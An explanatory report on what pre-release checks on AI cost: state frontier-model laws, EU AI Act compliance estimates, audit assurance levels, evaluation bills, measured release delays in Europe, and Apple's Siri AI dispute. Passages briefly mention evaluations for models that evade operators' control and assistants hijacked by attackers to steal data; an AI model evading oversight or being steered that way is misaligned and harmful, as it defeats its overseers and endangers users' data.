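# What slower AI deployment costs, and when it is worth it

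## What can slow an AI release

AI deployment is the step between building an AI system and having people use it, and developers and governments add checks to that step. Company staff test the system for dangerous abilities, outsiders audit the company's safety practices, and officials may ask to see the system before the public does. All of these checks cost money, and some delay the release. Supporters argue that a few weeks of testing do little harm compared with an accident that kills people. Critics answer that the delay keeps a useful product from people who need it, including some whose lives it might have saved. Both can be right about different checks and different systems, so a judgement has to start from a specific check and its effect on a specific release.

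Some of these systems do one job, such as reading medical scans or driving a car. Others are general-purpose, and the most capable of those available at a given time are called frontier models, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model more precisely in law, as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they put most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Estimates differ on how many companies this covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates five to eight. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, relies on outside estimates of training runs and finds only three models above the threshold as of May 2026, all from xAI and OpenAI.

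### From training to use

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Companies keep modifying models after the main training run, so training has no clear end. Under the state laws, a substantially modified version needs a new report, just as a new model does. A check tied to release can therefore recur with each large update.

A model's first users are usually the developer's own staff. Internal deployment, the use of a finished model inside the company that built it, can begin long before the public hears of the model. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of the law known as SB 53, requires a large developer to describe how it reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, and to send the state summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three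 months. The developer still decides when to go ahead. If it delays internal deployment, it mostly hurts itself, since its engineers carry on with an older model. If the delay comes after internal deployment, the company already has the benefit of the new model and outsiders do not.

The company's own tests, called evaluations, come next or run alongside internal use. They measure what a model can do or how it behaves. The evaluations that most affect a release check whether the model can give expert-level help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without human supervision, or evade its operators' control. The three states define catastrophic risk as the risk that one of these leads to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Testing takes staff and computing time. A bad result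 can cause a much longer delay, because the company then has to build a safeguard and test again. The developer pays for that work and misses out on sales during the delay, while customers keep using the products they already have.

Outside evaluators need access to the model and time to learn its quirks. Under both the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, giving a model to a third party for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can bring in testers before it has published anything. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models commit to outside evaluation. CSIS explains that they can skip it if the model resembles one already accepted as safe or if they cannot find suitable experts.

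In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check the developer's systems, practices and claims. The auditor can do this at any time of year, so an audit need not delay the release of any particular model.

Government review is formally voluntary in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess models before public release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) directs agencies to design a framework under which a developer can give the government access to a model with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. Taxpayers fund the officials'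 work, while any delay affects the developer and its future customers.

Giving those trusted partners the model first is an example of staged access, in which selected users get a model before everyone else. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Staged access delays some users more than others. A bank with early access can start repairing its systems while a small software firm without it has to wait until the model is open to anyone, or to any paying customer.

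Even then, most of the benefit is still to come. A hospital has to test the model on its own cases, connect it to its records, train its staff and satisfy its regulators. The hospital pays for this work, which might take a year, while its patients wait. If the work can't begin until the model is public, a 30-day hold before release delays the benefit by 30 days. If the hospital spends those 30 days preparing, the hold may not delay the benefit to patients at all.

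The earlier stages can also overlap, so their lengths do not simply add up. Suppose company tests take 21 days, an outside evaluation 28 and a government review 30. They take 79 days if run one after another, but 30 if started together. If the company needs those 30 days anyway to prepare the computers that will serve its customers, the checks add no time.

### Three costs that people confuse

Compliance cost is the money and staff time spent on meeting a rule, apart from any delay the rule causes. New York, for example, charges each large frontier developer a share of the cost of running the office that administers its AI law. If the office cost $8 million a year and eight developers paid equally (invented figures), each would owe $1 million a year, but the charge would not delay any model's release.

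Release delay is the gap between the day a developer would have released a system without the check and the day it actually did. Suppose a model is ready on 1 March. The developer gives the government 30 days to review it, then gives trusted partners two weeks, and releases it to the public on 14 April, 44 days after it was ready. The partner phase can stretch the practical delay past 30 days, according to the law firm note Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. How much of the wait counts as release delay depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. If it had always planned two weeks with partners, the release delay is 30 days. If it would also have spent March on its own tests, the release delay may be zero.

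Lost innovation covers products, firms and discoveries that a rule prevents or delays. For example, two founders might have a tool that scores loan applicants who have no bank history. EU law treats credit scoring as a high-risk use (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The founders might find that the paperwork and assessment would cost more than two years of expected sales, and build a scheduling app instead. Evidence for this kind of loss is hard to find because there is no delayed release to observe and regulators have no record of the abandoned product. Brookings reports a related worry that companies might keep their training runs just under the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law to avoid its duties.

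Confusing the three leads to wrong estimates. A complaint about paperwork, for example, is not evidence of delay. A subtler error is double counting. When a model comes out 30 days late, the products that other firms build on it may also be late. An analyst who values the model by everything people will build on it has already included those products, so adding their delay as a separate item of lost innovation counts the same loss twice.

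### What the rules require

Few of the main rules put a gate in front of a frontier model.

| Rule | Main requirements | Applies from | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework; transparency report before or with release; incident reports, normally within 15 days | January 2026 | No, documents only |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours; a filed disclosure statement; a share of the office's costs | 1 January 2027 | Only for failure to file or pay |
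| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Only for failure to file or pay; the audit is not a gate |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation and a copyright policy; for the most powerful models also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Yes, by intervention; no routine approval beforehand |
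| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Conformity assessment, risk management, technical documentation, monitoring after sale | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (built into products) | Yes, until the system passes its assessment |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Signed 2 June 2026 | No; it gives no authority for mandatory licensing |

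The state laws allow a developer to publish its transparency report on the day of release, so the report requires no waiting period. A system card, the technical document that companies commonly issue with a new model, can serve as the report. According to Brookings, much of California's law codifies practices that the large companies already say they follow. If they do follow them, complying with the law adds much less than the full cost of their safety work.

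The "no" in the last column needs a qualification. A large developer must follow the framework it has published, and in New York and Illinois a breach can bring a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If a company's framework promises not to release a model above some level of danger, that promise is therefore legally binding. The penalty is light, though, since a developer right at the $500 million threshold earns $1 million in about 18 hours. In both states, a large developer also needs a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but the statement covers names, addresses and owners, and nobody examines the model. Illinois charges $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

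The Illinois audit is the newest element. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York included outside checks in drafts of their bills but later removed them. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor with no financial ties to it, open its unredacted records to the auditor, and publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the findings. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework over the year, but cannot hold a model back. The date for the transparency reports is unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts them in 2028 along with the framework, but the bill's text gives that date for the framework and the audit and no date for the reports.

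Europe's heavier duties for general-purpose models begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and officials can also designate smaller models that they consider risky. A developer needs no permit to launch, but the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). The high-risk rules depend instead on how a system is used, for example in hiring, education or credit. They require the provider to pass a conformity assessment, a documented check against the law's requirements. Legislators have postponed these rules until the dates in the table, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, so they don't block any release before then.

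The executive order uses the word "voluntary" and creates no power to block a model, but the government has other powers. Ten days after the signing, it used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

### The order of the questions

Evaluating a proposed check involves answering seven questions. The early ones are mostly factual, and the later ones depend more on judgement.

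1. What does the check cost to carry out, and who pays?
2. How long does it hold the release back, compared with what the developer would have done anyway? A check that adds no time has no delay to price.
3. What is the lost time worth to the developer, to customers and to everyone else who would have benefited?
4. What does the wait achieve? Testers may find a fault, or defenders may repair their systems, but only if somebody uses the time. The answer also bears on how long to wait, since the tenth week may achieve less than the first.
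5. What will rivals do in the meantime? If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model next week, holding this one back protects fewer people.
6. Can whoever bears the loss make it up later? A survivable loss leaves a firm, a country or the species able to carry on and recover. Irreversible harm is harm that no later action can undo. Either can result from releasing too early, and either can result from waiting: a patient who dies before a treatment arrives does not get the time back.
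7. What will people use the system for? In a high-stakes use an error can kill, injure or seriously wrong someone. There the case is strongest for a verified system, one whose developer has shown by trial, certification or proof, before wide use, how well it performs the stated task. A tool that suggests film titles can go out on much thinner evidence.

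## Adding up the cost of tests and audits

A company that tests a system, submits to an audit and keeps records for a regulator pays for staff time, computing, the auditor's fee, paperwork and yearly upkeep. Analysts usually start with staff time. They list the tasks a rule creates, estimate the hours each takes and multiply by an hourly wage. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) did this for the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, while the Commission was drafting the AI Act. They estimated that, for a typical system that cost €170,000 to develop, meeting the draft law's five main requirements would cost €29,277 a year. Making the system accurate and robust would cost the most, at €10,733, followed by human oversight at €7,764, record-keeping at €4,390, information for users at €3,627 and work on the training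 data at €2,763. Labour accounts for €10,977 of the total, and the rest is for outside data and services and for extra staff.

The assumed wage can affect a cost estimate as much as the assumed hours. For a privacy risk assessment under California's consumer privacy rules, economists working for the state assumed 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per company. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), objects that many small firms will have to hire specialists. At $148 an hour, the same 120 hours cost $17,760.

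The cost of maintaining a compliance system is easy to underestimate. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk AI system needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures, responsibilities and records that govern how it designs, tests and repairs its product. Renda and colleagues estimated that such a system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. At that rate, five years of maintenance costs €357,000, which is more than the highest estimate for set-up.

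### Why evaluation bills have not fallen

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examines the computing cost of evaluating models on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers use to compare them. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the bill for running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, even though the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year.

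Testing costs rise because testers move on to new models, which tend to be larger and to write much longer reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for every fragment of text, so if the price per fragment falls tenfold and the new model uses a hundred times as many fragments, the bill rises tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a run using whichever model held the top score grew by a factor of between 3 and 18 each year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A single run of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, cost thousands of dollars for some models, but the trend on that benchmark is uncertain because the data cover only 19 models.

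A few thousand dollars is trivial for a frontier developer, but repeated runs add up. Suppose a test costs $5,000 a run. Running it five times on each of 20 versions of a model, some with safeguards and some without, would cost $500,000. The developer pays less than this because it runs its own model at cost, while the benchmark figures use market prices. But those figures leave out the pay of the biologists and security specialists who design the tests for dangerous abilities and read the results. Academic groups don't get the developer's discount, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that the expense is shifting independent testing from universities to private firms.

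### Four levels of audit

Audits vary far more in price than benchmarks do, because an audit can be anything from three weeks of outside testing to permanent inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to tell them apart. A level describes how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

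| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and actual practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
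| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the insides of key systems, decision records, staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
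| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, and can report something like "in three weeks of testing we found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack". A level 2 auditor gathers more evidence directly, by rerunning a sample of the company's own tests and checking that the model under examination is the one customers are using, and can then report that the company followed its own rule for deciding on a release. The yearly Illinois audit of a developer's compliance looks closest to level 2. Level 1 would be a poor fit because it covers one system and reveals little about the rest of the company.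 Such an audit can be right about a well-behaved public product and miss a riskier model that staff use internally.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible, so their prices for those two levels are guesses about a service nobody could yet buy. They offer all their prices "with very high uncertainty". Several of them work for organisations that test models, so they know something about the costs but also have an interest in audits looking affordable.

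The auditor's fee is only part of the expense. Company staff also have to sit for interviews, find documents and set up secure access, which takes more time at higher audit levels. A changed filter or a newly connected tool can make part of an audit misleading within weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want extra reviews after major releases and incidents. A company that updates its models often should budget for more than one audit fee a year.

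### Rival estimates for Europe's high-risk rules

Published estimates of what the EU AI Act costs a company with one high-risk system range from under €20,000 to €600,000. The lowest comes from Renda and colleagues, who put the certification of a single system at €16,800 to €23,000. The highest come from industry. The German AI Association, a trade body, and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture capital firm, interviewed 23 AI providers for a study of the Act's technical standards, according to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, cites that study's cost figures alongside her own estimate in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026). Small companies expect to pay up to €200,000 a year, according to Digital Poland's *We are at risk of regulatory failure* (2025).

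| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues | €29,277 a year | One system, if the firm does none of the work already |
| Renda and colleagues | €16,800–23,000 | Certifying one system |
| Renda and colleagues | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | One firm without a quality management system |
| German AI Association, as cited by Bonefeld-Dahl | €300,000 a year to operate, over €200,000 for certification, €100,000 for staff | One firm |
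| Bonefeld-Dahl | €320,000–600,000, then up to €150,000 a year | One firm with 50 workers |
| Digital Poland | Up to €200,000 a year | One small firm |

Much of the gap arises because some figures are per AI system and others are per firm. A firm sets up a quality management system once and can use it for every product it sells, so with three products a €330,000 quality management system costs €110,000 per product. Some of the industry figures may also count the same cost twice. Bonefeld-Dahl's upper figure of €600,000 equals the sum of the German association's three items, one of which is already a yearly operating cost, and she then adds as much as €150,000 a year.

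The estimates also differ in how much of the work they treat as new. A firm that sells a medical scanner tests its accuracy whether or not the AI Act requires it. Renda and colleagues cut their estimate by about 36% for 2025 to allow for existing practice and for learning over time, which lowers €29,277 to roughly €18,700. But they left out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, which a small firm is especially likely to need. They also warned that bodies qualified to certify AI were in extremely short supply, so early certificates could cost much more than they estimated.

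These choices led to a public dispute in 2021. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years, and up to €400,000 for a small firm. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the Commission's study, replied that he had misused its numbers. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) suggested that he had applied the study's compliance cost of 17% of development spending to all AI investment, although CEPS expected only about 10% of systems to count as high-risk. The €400,000 appeared to be CEPS's highest set-up cost for a quality system plus a year's maintenance.

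CEPS's arithmetic was right, but the 10% is an assumption. If the true share is 20%, the total doubles. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which classified the products of 628 German start-ups, urges the EU to revisit its assumption about that share.

The argument about quality systems is harder to settle. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left the cost of these systems out of the official estimate on the grounds that most companies that make AI already have one. A reply to Mueller in Tech Monitor described a firm that has to build one from scratch as a "truly exceptional case". That is plausible for makers of medical devices or industrial machines, which product safety law already covers, but much less so for a two-year-old software company that sells a hiring tool.

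Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that the €400,000 would cut profits by 40% at an average small or medium-sized firm, with €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin. He counted a one-off cost against a single year's profit. If the firm spreads a €330,000 set-up cost over five years and adds €71,400 a year for maintenance, it pays about €137,000 a year, or 14% of profit. That is a heavy charge, but about a third of the figure Bonefeld-Dahl was still using in 2026.

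The savings that the Commission claims for its Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2025 proposal to lighten the Act, need the same care, because more than half of them have nothing to do with testing or auditing a system. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, puts the savings at up to €429.5 million a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) attributes €222.75 million of that total to dropping a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI. Commission staff assumed that this duty costs 222,750 companies €1,000 each.

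Delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready saves another €68 million to €204 million. Commission staff calculated this by multiplying a yearly cost of €200 million to €600 million by 34%, the average increase that surveyed companies expected without the standards. But 40% of respondents gave no figure, and the average is 34% only if they are counted as expecting no increase. Excluding them raises the average to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. Commission staff also estimated that about 7,000 more firms could use a simplified quality management system, but did not estimate how much this would save. If each firm saved €30,000 (an invented figure), that would add €210 million in one-off savings.

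The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a much larger figure, €5 billion, as the saving by 2029 from the whole digital package, which also changes rules on data and cybersecurity. The German AI Association (2026) instead attributes the €5 billion to the AI proposal.

All of these sources have a stake in the cost figures. The trade bodies represent the firms that will pay. The Commission had reason to estimate low costs in 2021, when it was promoting the new law, and high costs in 2025, when it was promoting relief from it. Niestadt points out that the Commission originally put the maximum cost at €10,000 per company, now accepts that several of its estimates could be too low, and did no separate impact assessment for the changes.

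### Asking chatbots for the price

Official estimates in the United States have problems too. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, which found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. As an alternative, he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. For California's privacy risk assessment, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours in the first year and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250, compared with the official 120. For a proposed federal reporting rule on advanced models, the official estimate works out to about 333 hours per company, and the chatbots estimated 280, 380 and 1,140.

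*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) reports results from the same method for New York's RAISE Act: 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. It also applies the method to AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Most of the estimates fell between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years, and the highest was 13.4 times the lowest.

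Rinehart concludes that governments underestimate the burden, but his evidence is weak. He had no record of the hours real companies had spent, so he could not test whether the chatbots' estimates were accurate. Agreement among the chatbots adds little evidence, because developers train them on much of the same text. Each chatbot set its own wage rates for AB 1018. Grok's breakdown averages about $80 an hour, but its final calculations used $65 and $70.

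A bigger problem is that the ten-year totals look inflated. California's economists put the cost of risk assessments at $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. That adds up to at most $765 million over ten years, but Rinehart reports $4 billion to $7 billion. His totals for AB 1018 also look too high. The highest first-year cost for a developer was $132,000. Even at twice that rate, ten years would cost $2.6 million, but his top estimate is $8.3 million. The estimates of hours are more usable than the dollar totals, though only as rough guesses. Rinehart himself calls the estimates in his first article "heroic".

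### A $50 billion company and a €3 million start-up

If a frontier developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue buys a level 2 audit for $1 million, the fee is 0.002% of its revenue, or about ten and a half minutes' worth. A deliberately high estimate would include triple the audit fee ($3 million), $2 million of computing for evaluations, ten full-time staff at $400,000 each, and 2,810 hours of work on documents at $250 an hour. Those hours are the top chatbot estimate for the RAISE Act. The total is about $9.7 million, which is 0.02% of revenue, or less than two hours' worth.

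The start-up has €3 million in revenue and one high-risk product to certify. If it already has a quality management system, the first-year cost is €46,000 to €52,000 by Renda and colleagues' figures, which is under 2% of revenue. If it has to build one, the first-year cost is €222,000 to €359,000, or 7% to 12% of revenue, and each later year costs about €100,000. At 7% to 12% of its revenue, the large company would pay $3.7 billion to $6 billion.

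Most of the cost of tests and audits is fixed, so it takes up a smaller share of revenue at firms that sell more. This is the basis for the claim that audit rules entrench large firms. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* makes the similar point that adding up compliance costs for a whole economy can hide a disproportionate effect on small firms.

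However, the law treats the two companies differently. The Illinois audit applies only to developers above both the revenue and the computing threshold, so it exempts large firms that train no frontier model and small laboratories that do. A $1 million audit costs a developer with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, and the start-up owes nothing. As written, the Illinois rule works slightly against entrenchment, because it imposes a small cost on the leaders and none on most of their challengers.

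The exemption makes deployment less safe, since a developer with few customers can still have a dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues would instead set the level of audit by how close a company's systems are to the state of the art. A young laboratory with little revenue would then need at least a level 1 audit. For the €3 million start-up, $300,000 or more would be a serious expense. But a laboratory that can pay to train a frontier model must have raised far more than that from investors, so its funding is a better measure of what it can afford than its sales.

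The claim that compliance costs entrench established firms is much stronger for the EU's high-risk rules, which have no revenue threshold. An established manufacturer that already runs a quality management system pays perhaps €50,000 extra for a new AI product, while a new competitor may pay several times as much. Small firms get lighter requirements, but some of this relief saves them little. The Commission estimated that extending simplified documents to slightly larger firms would save each one €2,000, whereas a simpler quality management system could save far more.

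Any size threshold also creates what the German AI Association calls a "cliff effect", in which one funding round or a burst of hiring pushes a company over the limit and it immediately loses its lighter treatment. How much this matters depends on the added cost. A cost of 0.2% of revenue gives an American developer little reason to keep its revenue below $500 million, but a European firm that suddenly needs a full quality management system could lose a good part of a year's profit.

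A legal exemption also does not always protect a small firm from its customers' demands. The German AI Association complains that large companies can use contracts to pass their compliance duties down to small suppliers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the frontier developers they buy from. If governments did this, a small laboratory exempt from the Illinois audit could still have to pay for one to win a government contract.

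## Measuring how long rules hold back a release

Unlike an auditor's fee, the delay a rule causes can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe when the system would have been released without the rule. Analysts have to use a proxy.

Most estimates of how long rules delay a release compare launch dates in two countries. If a model comes out in the United States on 1 March and in France on 1 June, French users waited three months longer. But that gap includes delays from every cause, such as a shortage of computing power or an unfinished French version. The comparison can also miss a delay. If a developer holds back its launch everywhere until the product meets EU law, there is no gap between the launch dates, even though the law delayed both launches. The comparison would also miss a US government review that delayed both launches by 30 days.

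Counting from a company's announced date can give a wrong measure of the delay that rules cause, because software often ships late for engineering reasons. A company that expects a long review may also allow for it when it picks the date, which hides the delay. And a company in a dispute with a regulator has a reason to announce an early date that it might never have met.

Another substitute is to compare similar products. If one company launches an assistant in Europe and its rival does not, the law evidently does not keep out every assistant. The two products may work differently, though, or one company may accept a legal risk that the other won't.

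### The 375 releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the largest count so far. It uses the comparison between countries and covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and gives the most likely reason for each delay or absence, judged from public sources.

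Of the 375 releases, the companies delayed or withheld 11% (about 41) in the EU and 7% (about 26) in the UK. GovAI also refers to 68 cases of delay or non-release. That is close to the sum of the two counts, so a model that arrived late in both markets seems to count twice. Dividing 68 by 375 would give 18%, which is too high for either market.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. In another nine, the main cause seems to be something else, such as limited computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The attributions depend on what the companies and others said publicly, and a company may blame a regulator rather than admit that its product was late. Even if a quarter of the 56 were wrong, regulation would still be the main cause of 42 of the 68.

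The 11% doesn't measure how long people waited, because it counts a model that came a few weeks late the same as one that never came. The clearest figure is for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which reached EU users of the company's web app 71 days after American users. At the time, it ranked as the most capable model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. European software firms did not have to wait, because Anthropic opened its API, which developers use to build the model into their own products, in both places at once. UK users never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

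If, hypothetically, every delayed model had arrived 71 days late, the average delay across all EU releases would be about eight days. That average would not reflect how good the late models were or whether an equally good one was already available, the two things that matter most to users.

Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, which raises the overall figure. If Meta accounted for a quarter of all the releases (again an invented share), the rate for the other three companies together would be 6%. Meta may have faced more risk under data protection law because it holds so many personal posts and photographs. It also gave many of its models away, so it lost less revenue by skipping a market. Either would make Meta's rate a poor guide to what a company that sells access to its models will do.

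Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that the companies had built up their legal departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere, and that regulators had made it clearer how data protection law applies to language models. If the legal departments explain the change, companies have replaced some of the delay with spending on compliance. If the clearer rules explain it, some of the earlier delays came from uncertainty about the law rather than from its requirements.

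The zero for 2026 also leaves out several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, that went only to selected organisations. Because they had no public release anywhere, they could not count as late in Europe. Release dates also don't show when people lose access to a product after launch, as happened when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023 and when US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model in 2026. GovAI thinks American national security concerns may now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation is.

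### Why data protection law appears and the AI Act does not

GovAI identified data protection law as the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training a model with personal data. In the EU this means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to have a legal basis for using information about identifiable people. A developer that trains on text and pictures from the web inevitably collects a lot of this information. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than models that handle text, perhaps because a face or a voice can easily identify someone.

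The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so it covers all 96 months of the data. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and cover only the last ten months, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. That is a fair conclusion about the period but weak evidence about the future, because companies had little to fear from breaking the Act before the Commission could fine them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that GovAI's researchers also warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

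Later findings concern missing documents more than missing models. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they trained on. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 were all released in the EU after this duty began, without the required kind of summary. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that about a third of the summaries it looked for did not exist on the day enforcement started. Many of the others were vague. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used, and none listed the websites its own software had collected data from.

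So when a document was not ready, these companies released the model anyway. This keeps the delay from the AI Act low, but only because the companies do not fully comply. Stricter enforcement could change that, though it may not come soon. The unit that evaluates models for the Commission had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). We would learn much more about the AI Act from repeating GovAI's count for the year from August 2026 than from the existing count.

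### Siri AI and the reasons companies give

Companies also hold back features of phones and apps in Europe, which a count of model releases can miss. A commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed European law for holding back OpenAI's video tool Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. This groups several laws together as one cause. Sora, for example, was unavailable in both the EU and the UK in January 2025, and the AI Act cannot be the whole explanation because it does not apply in the UK. The explanation could be data protection law, which is similar in both markets, or a shortage of computing power.

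Apple's new assistant allows a better test. On 8 June 2026 the company unveiled Siri AI and said EU users would not get it on iPhones or iPads. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law under which very large platforms, called gatekeepers, must let other companies' products use the same operating system features as their own. The case is a good example of how to check a company's stated reason, but because the DMA is a competition law, it is not evidence about the cost of safety testing.

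Apple argues that the DMA would force it to let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases and act inside other apps, and that attackers can hijack such assistants to steal data. It proposed to launch Siri AI at once and, over 18 months, introduce an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that would give rival assistants safe access to these features. The Commission refused. Its *EU Citizens Q&A* replies that nothing in the DMA bans new products, and that Apple offered no concrete compliant proposal beyond an exemption of 18 months or more. It adds that the exemption would be illegal and might have entrenched Apple's position. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who called the decision to delay "Apple's and Apple's only".

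Both accounts describe a period of about 18 months in which Siri AI would have had access that its rivals lacked. Apple's plan would have made the makers of other assistants wait for that access, but the Commission refused the plan, so iPhone owners are waiting for Siri AI instead.

Apple offers Siri AI to EU users on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones. The EU has not designated the Mac and Vision Pro operating systems as gatekeepers under the DMA (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*). The company, the product and the users are the same, and the GDPR and the AI Act apply equally to Macs and iPhones. The DMA is the obvious legal difference, so it very probably explains why iPhones lack the assistant.

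That does not prove Apple had to withhold it, because a company that wanted to turn the public against the DMA would also withhold the product exactly where the DMA applies. The main explanations compare as follows.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple could not comply safely in time | EU Macs, where the duty does not apply, get Siri AI; hijacked assistants are a real risk | The DMA allows security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate |
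| Apple wants to weaken the DMA | Apple formally asked for its repeal in September 2025 | Withholding the assistant makes the iPhone less attractive in a market of 450 million people |
| Siri AI was unfinished | Many languages were still missing from the test version | Apple offers it on EU Macs and on iPhones elsewhere |

Apple (2025) asked for the DMA's repeal in its response to the Commission's review of the law. Wanting repeal gives Apple a motive to blame the law for delays, though a company that truly found the law unworkable would also ask for repeal. The Commission has an interest too, because it proposed the DMA and enforces it.

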